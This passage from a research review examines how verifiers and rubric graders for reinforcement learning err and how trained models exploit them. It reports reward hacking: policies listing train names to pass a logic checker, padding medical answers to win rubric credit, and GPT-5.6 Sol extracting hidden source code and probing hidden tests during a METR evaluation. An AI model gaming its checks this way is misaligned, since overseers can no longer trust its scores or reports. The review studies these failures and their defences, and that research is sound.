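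DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to read the proof along with the criticisms and judge whether the problems were real and justified the score. After DeepSeek added this judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. DeepSeek measured that improvement with the meta-verifier too, so some of it may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

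The meta-verifier checks the errors on the list but doesn't look for missing ones. To catch those, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof. A proof counted as flawed if enough runs found a problem that the meta-verifier confirmed, and as correct if no run did. In the last rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human experts. An error that the verifier misses in every run would still get through.

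The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and, with a lot of extra computation, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematics suits this design because experts nearly always agree on whether a step follows. By contrast, two reviewers of a research proposal can agree that it has a weakness but disagree about whether the weakness matters.

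### Graders that prefer expert writing

For writing, Meta's researchers used published expert work as the standard. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes the experiments, which Meta published on a research blog in September. The researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. They then asked a language model which version was better, showing it the two versions in both orders.

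The judges preferred the AI's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI's version scored higher every time. According to Meta, these rubrics rewarded breadth and fluency and penalised authors for things they had left out on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards inclusion in other rubrics.

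Meta's remedy is called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, the technical paper that followed, present it as a way to improve how AI research agents communicate. It has four steps:

1. Pair passages by experts with a model's attempts at the same assignment.
2. Have a language model write rubrics, and revise its instructions until the experts' passages score higher.
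3. Train the policy against the resulting rubrics.
4. Repeat with the improved policy's writing, which may have weaknesses that the old rubrics miss.

The revision step changes the general instructions for writing rubrics, so the revised instructions can apply to papers that weren't used to develop them. In a preliminary test with 52 sections from 13 papers, the human score minus the AI score on the held-out papers rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds.

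Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. With human writing set at 10, the best version scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. A version trained on stories improved from 2.8 to 8.2. The method worked much less well on Wikipedia articles, where the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Meta attributes this partly to the model that judged outputs during training. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless claimed on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem".

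In 18 of the 38 human judgements, researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, readers of stories preferred it 19 times. This is good evidence that training improved the writing. But all 38 judgements compared the trained model with its untrained version, so the claim that it writes nearly as well as an expert rests instead on rubrics that Meta had revised until the experts won.

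Novaknown treats the judges' original preference for AI text as a mistake, and it probably was in most cases. But some human-written introductions are bad, and an AI's version could be better. A rubric that must always favour the human could also end up rewarding habits that distinguish people from language models but don't improve the writing. Even if it works as intended, it can't rate a passage above the expert's, because Meta revised it to prefer the expert's. The most useful next test would be for outside experts to compare the original sections with the trained model's, without knowing which is which.

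### Having a model build the whole test

A model can do some of the construction work. Li and colleagues also had an AI agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, create entire benchmarks, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. The agent revised each benchmark over ten rounds, trying to make it harder.

With no human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0, so the test could hardly distinguish between strong models. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a one-sentence description of the goal, and 65.9 on the version it built from a detailed specification and selected sources. For a benchmark on recognising dead-end research ideas, the difference was smaller (90.7 and 84.4).

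A benchmark can also be hard because its tasks are broken, so each reference solution had to score at least 0.9, and language-model judges reviewed every version. The judges found evidence files that gave away the answers and a supposed textbook chapter that was a university's home page.

These results come from benchmarks of just ten tasks, and the result without human direction comes from a single run. Muse Spark also built the benchmarks, attempted them and judged their quality, so it could have missed its own mistakes. Still, the agent could produce working tasks and grading code. It did much worse at deciding what was worth testing, the part that depends most on expert judgement.

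### Grading the graders

To test a grader, researchers need outputs with verdicts they trust. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer and a response by the model QwQ-32B. Two people labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and a third reviewed the labels. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

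The benchmark varies whether the grader gets only the final answer or the full response, and how much it can write before giving a verdict. With only the final answer and almost no room to write, the best grader was right 89.07% of the time. Because 55% of the responses are wrong, a grader that rejected all of them would be right 55% of the time.

That average combines very different results across subjects. The best grader was right 96.48% of the time in chemistry, 91.78% in physics and 89.16% in biology. Because the subjects are about equal in size, the average implies that it was right only about 79% of the time in mathematics. Models trained specifically as verifiers tended to reject correct answers written in an unfamiliar form, while general-purpose models were more likely to accept wrong ones.

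In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) had coding models write 603 programs to check office tasks such as financial memos and spreadsheets. Every program gave full marks to the reference answer. To test the programs, the researchers then changed the most important number in the reference answers for 38 of the tasks to a wrong one.

None of the 38 programs failed the damaged document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it was one criterion among many, so the score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. As in the fever example, points for good content outweighed a serious error. Shi and colleagues similarly recommend failing the whole document if a central fact is wrong.

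Their language-model judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5, because the software that prepared the memo for the judge had left out the charts. It still marked the chart criteria as met, even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. After the researchers added a model that could read images, the memo scored 0.98, and the judge detected that another model's chart showed a loss as a gain.

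Shi and colleagues now use programs for criteria that must give the same result every time, such as counts and formats, and a judge for the rest. They report that the programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This is weak evidence that the programs catch errors, because a program that passed everything would score 100%. The items the judge had rejected would be a much better test.

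### Why average agreement can mislead

VerifyBench's responses all come from one model that hadn't trained against any of the graders, so its mistakes weren't shaped by what the graders reward. A model trained against a grader produces more and more of whatever that grader rewards. The outputs that matter most later in training may therefore be almost absent from the test set.

Suppose one output in 100 contains a trick, such as a confident reference to a study that doesn't exist, and the grader always gives such outputs its highest score. The trick lowers the grader's measured accuracy by at most one percentage point, which nobody would notice. But a system that chooses the best of 16 outputs will pick one with the trick about 15% of the time, and one that chooses the best of 100 will do so about 63% of the time. Training can also make the trick more common. If half of the policy's outputs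 eventually contain it, a grader that was 95% accurate at the start will be wrong on at least half of all outputs, even though the grader hasn't changed.

Damaged copies of good outputs are more useful than a larger sample of ordinary outputs, because the trick stays rare in ordinary outputs. A builder can take an output that experts rated highly, change one important fact, and check that the grader prefers the original. Similar tests work for the known biases of language-model judges, which Wolfe lists as preferences for longer answers, for answers in a particular position and for the judge's own writing. A builder can pad an answer without adding information, swap the order of two answers, or have the judge compare its own writing with equally good work by another model.

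These tests cover only the weaknesses that someone thought of. To find the others, experts need to read the current policy's outputs, starting with those the grader scores highest, because false positives there do the most harm. Reading a few dozen outputs at regular intervals during training can reveal more about a grader than thousands of cases where it agrees with experts on outputs from a model that was never trained against it.

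## How accurate a verifier must be

A verifier with 5% error rates can be accurate enough for training but poor at picking out a rare good answer. The accuracy needed depends on how the verifier is used, how often the policy succeeds, and whether the verifier's errors are independent. In the simplest case, the verifier errs at random, at fixed rates that don't depend on what the policy learns.

A verifier that accepts or rejects outputs has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of good outputs it accepts, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of bad outputs it accepts.

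### The learning signal

If the policy succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is

q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·q

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. A policy that always fails earns 0.3 on average, and one that always succeeds earns 0.9. Raising the policy's success rate by 10 points therefore raises the expected reward by 6 points instead of 10. The constant 0.3 doesn't affect training under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

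Youden's index, or J, is the share of good answers a verifier accepts (the true positive rate, TPR) minus the share of bad answers it accepts (the false positive rate, FPR). While J is positive, good answers receive more reward on average than bad ones, so random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours bad answers. A verifier that accepts only 40% of good answers still pushes training in the right direction if it accepts just 10% of bad ones.

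GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In large groups, the average gap between good and bad answers becomes J/√(m(1 − m)), where m is the expected reward. This changes the size of the signal but not its direction, so two verifiers with the same J can give signals of different sizes. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per task, a verifier that accepts 10% of bad answers but rejects no good ones leaves about 81% of the signal a perfect verifier would give. One that rejects 10% of good answers but accepts no bad ones leaves about 91%. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the two percentages swap.

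GRPO's normalisation also cancels the obvious correction for noise. As Cai and colleagues explain, a builder who knows the verifier's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) can replace each reward r with (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which on average equals the true reward. This only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the builder has to apply any correction after normalisation.

### Choosing among outputs

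Selection requires a much more accurate verifier than training does. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are good, and the verifier accepts 95% of good outputs (TPR) and 5% of bad ones (FPR). Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The verifier accepts 47.5 of each on average, so only half of the accepted outputs are good.

Harder tasks make this worse because there are fewer good outputs to accept. The table keeps the TPR at 95%.

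| Success rate | Accepted outputs that are good, at 5% FPR | FPR needed for 90% to be good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 83% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |

Establishing that an FPR is this low takes a lot of labelled data. If a verifier accepts none of n bad outputs, its FPR could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.56% therefore requires the verifier to reject about 540 bad outputs without accepting any, and showing that it is below 0.11% requires about 2,700.

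Generating more outputs doesn't help, because the extra outputs contain the same mix of good and bad. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of submitting a good answer when a system makes N attempts at a task and picks at random from those the verifier accepts:

(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. In the example, a is 4.75% and s is 9.5%. With 10 attempts, the system submits a good answer 32% of the time. With 50 attempts, at least one is good 92% of the time, but the system submits a good one only 50% of the time. More attempts cannot raise that rate above 50%.

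This limit comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They had models write programs for two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, used the original tests to accept or reject the programs, and then ran much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger suites. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could close the gap.

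A wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. Easy tasks tend to be solved in the first few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

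The tests had no false negatives, but false negatives matter less than false positives here. A system can keep trying until the verifier accepts a correct answer, unless the verifier rejects every correct answer to the task.

Iyengar also finds that the FPR rises with the ability of the model that writes the answers. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, so a larger share of its wrong programs get accepted. An FPR measured on an old model's outputs may therefore be too low for a newer, stronger one. The rise in FPR is consistent with the result about weaker models, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share is smaller for a stronger model because it makes fewer mistakes.

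If the verifier gives scores, a stricter threshold can get around the limit, provided it removes bad outputs faster than good ones. Suppose raising the threshold lowers the TPR from 95% to 50% and the FPR from 5% to 0.5%. Then, when 5% of all outputs are good, 84% of accepted outputs are good. The system needs about 34 attempts per accepted output instead of 11, so it gains accuracy by using more compute. But this works only if few bad outputs get very high scores, and a small test set contains too few such outputs to show whether that is true.

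### Training with injected errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the theory of random errors by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped a test suite's verdicts at different rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| FPR | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
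|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely. At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives, as the calculation above predicts for a policy that usually fails. Rad and colleagues link this difference to the speed of late-stage convergence, but their formula for that speed favours a verifier with no false negatives, so the policy's low success rate seems a better explanation.

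Their theory also predicts that a verifier with random errors and positive J slows training but eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The experiment doesn't test this, because it stopped after two passes through the data. The prediction also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, their equations show the policy settling at a lower accuracy when J is lower. Even if the prediction holds, a developer with a fixed computing budget ends up with a worse model, because the model learns more slowly.

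*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one study it cites, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was still 0.4.

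A developer therefore can't predict from J alone how much noise a particular model will tolerate. The evidence is also skewed toward Qwen models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use one. In another experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Whatever the cause, a good result for Qwen under noisy rewards is weak evidence that the verifier was accurate enough.

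### Training with real verifiers

Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based answer checker with a language-model judge as the source of reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the same work measured both verifiers' errors on MATH-500. The rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. Training with the rule checker raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.2% to 41.1%, while training with the judge raised it only to 29.6%.

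That difference is larger than we would expect from J alone. A judge's errors are not random, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

Real false positives don't always do this much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred extra ones. Zhang committed to the main analysis before seeing the results. After 400 training steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's reward was 8.37 points higher when trained on the original tests than on the extra ones, but its success rate on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). Two other small models gave similar results.

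Part of the explanation is that many of the false positives weren't wrong. When Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests, only 47.6% contained wrong code. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. The model was also already writing most of the wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common.

However, training improved success on new tasks by only about 2 points on average, so the largest plausible loss, roughly 0.75 points, would be more than a third of the gain. The result is good evidence that small models don't quickly learn to exploit ordinary gaps in tests, but it provides little evidence about larger models or longer training.

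### Errors that don't average out

Random errors are relatively harmless because they are independent. If a verifier accepts a bad answer by chance, it will probably reject the same answer next time, so over many attempts good answers still receive more reward. But a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time, so more attempts reinforce the mistake.

An error in the answer key likewise affects every attempt at a task, because it rewards the same wrong answer each time. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced correct answers in the key with mistakes the model tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

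A group of attempts can also share errors in less obvious ways. In Zhang's experiment, genuine passes and false positives earned the same reward, so the reward favored neither when a group contained both. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive signal went to code that failed the extra tests.

Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem. At that correlation, averaging over eight attempts reduces the noise only as much as averaging over 1.7 independent attempts would. Differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of the correlation.

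Adding more judges runs into the same obstacle, because judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. If the judges erred independently and each accepted half of all wrong answers, only about 14% would be accepted by that many. A majority vote can therefore make selection worse, when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found this on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, the set of science questions. In another study, nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones.

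Verifier errors are most dangerous when they depend on something the policy can learn to change, such as answer format. Cai and colleagues simulated a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in others, such as decimals. J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35, so the theory of random errors predicts that training will improve the model. Instead, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6% on the six benchmarks. The simulated verifier also gave identical answers the same verdict, so a wrong answer that passed once passed every time.

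With the two corrections that Cai and colleagues propose, the model reached 31.2% and 31.9%. This is encouraging, since both corrections assume constant error rates. But those runs also used a different reward scaling, to stop GRPO's normalisation from cancelling the corrections, and that scaling may account for some of the gain.

A verifier with a high average J can also reward some bad answers more than good ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, so J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose also that the bad answers it accepts are all and only those that falsely claim a specialist has confirmed them. A bad answer with that claim always gets a reward of 1, while a good answer gets 0.9 on average, so training favours making the false claim over giving a good answer.

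## How trained models exploit verifiers

Training exploits a verifier's mistakes because it reinforces any feature that raises the score, wanted or not. The policy only has to produce such a feature by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks the policy can't yet solve honestly, because a passing attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in its group pass. Suppose seven of eight attempts are honest and fail, and the eighth passes because of a gap in the tests. After GRPO's usual normalisation, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If half the attempts had passed, each pass would have received only +1.

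Whether a trick comes to dominate a policy's outputs depends on how often the policy already uses it and how much reward it adds. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which researchers planted errors in a checker. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", the policy ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it accepted anything that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a planted error that worked only half the time, presumably because correct answers earned more reward.

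Policies also find verifier errors that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Developers would notice either failure immediately, but exploitation is harder to detect when the outputs still look like good answers.

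### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed that training against a reward model at first improved summaries and then made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton were the first to measure this pattern systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

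"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, or "gold" model, because human ratings are expensive. It trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's choices, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

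Their formulas give the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit erodes. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The distance grows slowly because KL divergence increases only with the logarithm of N. If the gold score peaked at the best of 100 outputs, then by this formula a system would have to choose among about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, since each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one.

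Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one. A model stood in for the raters, so the experiment leaves out errors from the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

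Researchers have since found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proposed a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

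### Exploiting the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI looked for the same pattern in training with rubrics. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses against the same rubrics but never supplied rewards. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak verifier matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier matched the panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria in both domains.

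To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier accepts it at the later checkpoint but did not at the earlier one. Then

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Training verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
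| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, almost two-thirds of the new credits were for criteria that no panel member thought the response had met. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

The false-credit rate can rise even if exploitation doesn't, because a policy that has stopped improving earns few new genuine credits. With 64 false credits per interval, the rate is 39% with 100 genuine credits and 65% with 34. Slower learning could therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it, since Mahmoud and colleagues also say that training produced more false credits of the same kinds.

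They sorted the 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three types. The examples here use the earlier question about a toddler's fever:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%): the criterion asks for a dose and how often to repeat it, and the response gives only the dose.
- Implicit content (34.6%): the criterion asks for a warning against adult tablets. The response only recommends the children's version, and the verifier infers the warning.
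- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the criterion asks for the correct dose, and the response says only that the dose depends on weight.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar for both and barely changed during training. This suggests that the policy learned to write broad, plausible responses that a lenient grader would accept on many criteria, rather than finding one phrase that fooled the verifier.

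Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, which neither the training verifiers nor the panel graded. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The researchers report that the weak-verifier model lost 25% of its gain, but their scores imply about 19%. That model still finished well above its starting score, so on this test exploitation erased only part of the improvement.

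### How far to trust the panel

The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, the members had macro F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3. The strong training verifier scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the errors attributed to the verifier may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

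The weak verifier scored 76.3 and 74.5. Its agreement with experts was only four to six points lower than the stronger verifier's, but by the end of medical training it was exploited roughly three times as much. A builder who compared the two only on existing outputs could easily have concluded that the cheaper one was good enough.

Requiring all three panel members to agree didn't bring the panel closer to the experts either (80.5 and 80.3). Each member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so they probably share mistakes, although noise in the experts' labels would also limit the scores. Each training configuration ran only once. Scale AI sells evaluation data and has a commercial interest in showing that cheap verifiers fail, so replication by outside researchers would be valuable.

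### Exploiting the rubric

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the verifier applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the panel compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong verifier. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

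| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics heavily favored inclusion, which likely explains this result. The policy could earn points by adding material and lost little when some of it was wrong. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses included 60.4% of safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, while performance on criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly. Longer responses also contained more false claims.

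But the comparison without a rubric favoured the original model's style. Judges had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which are all reasonable standards. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the judges' majority vote favoured the original in 57% of non-tied cases. The drop in factual correctness is the most worrying result, since longer answers are no excuse for it, and physicians should check it.

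Better verification still helped. On the medical prompts, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. On the science prompts, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Gaming strict checkers

Models can exploit a verifier even when it isn't a language model. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule produces the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

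Helff and colleagues detected this by renaming the trains and cars and testing the same answer again. A genuine rule still works, but a list of names fails. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 used the shortcut on 4 and GPT-5-nano on 368. GPT-5-mini never used it at low reasoning effort but used it on more than 80 puzzles at high effort. Eight other models never used it, and as far as the researchers could tell, none of them had gone through RLVR.

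They conclude that RLVR-trained models do this systematically, but their results are more mixed. GPT-5-nano accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts, and two of the three OLMo models used none even though they had RLVR training. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training than its predecessor, used 13.

A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming test. With the original checker, the two scores separated around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero.

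The renaming test works because the rule doesn't depend on names. Most fuzzy tasks have no exact symmetry like this, although a builder can sometimes find a partial one. For example, in a question about treating a child's fever, changing the child's weight should change the recommended dose.

Models can also exploit the scoring of an evaluation. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

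| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, while scoring it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. The evaluation also can't show whether training caused the cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. In August 2026, METR also linked the July attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to the agents' interest in how an evaluation's scorer worked.

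### Defences that change the reward

Gupta and Joshi conclude that researchers have tested most defences against only one kind of error. The simplest defence is to look for exploitable errors in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by fuzzing, which means giving the verifier many generated inputs and looking for ones it wrongly accepts. Fuzzing suits implementation mistakes, such as a checker that accepts printed text as proof that a program works.

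Deliberate attacks can expose gaps in a verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. But a failed attack doesn't show that the verifier has no gaps, because a policy in training makes far more attempts and its outputs keep changing.

Using a stronger verifier is among the best-supported ways to reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues found less exploitation and better HealthBench scores with a stronger verifier. But stronger verifiers cost more to run, and they don't fix a rubric that omits important faults. Verifiers can also miss a larger share of wrong answers as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi's review describes a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

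*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead combines several reward models, so that a bad output has to exploit errors in more than one of them to score well. This helps less when the models make the same errors, and it requires training and running the extra models.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a method that needs no extra models. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric and scores all responses to a prompt on the ones that remain. A response format that satisfies "well organised" without adding content then earns nothing for it on steps where that criterion is missing. The researchers, several of them also at Scale AI, used GPT-4o-mini to supply rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the gold score. The results for their 8-billion-parameter models were:

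| Test and training method | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with dropout. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than the dropout run's late average. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

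Removing more criteria isn't always better. With 60% removed, the late medical score was 0.5 points below the full-rubric run. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses, also did worse than the full rubric (27.0%). Yang and colleagues suggest it may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is already learning to exploit.

Overlapping criteria also weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. Doing so improved the gold score in both domains at every model size, but each condition had only one training run. Every response late in the full-rubric science run also reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain part of that run's collapse.

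Developers can also revise the rubric as the policy changes. In one study that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader, and the researchers proposed criteria to counter this. Meta's method for training writing models generates new rubrics for the improved policy's outputs.

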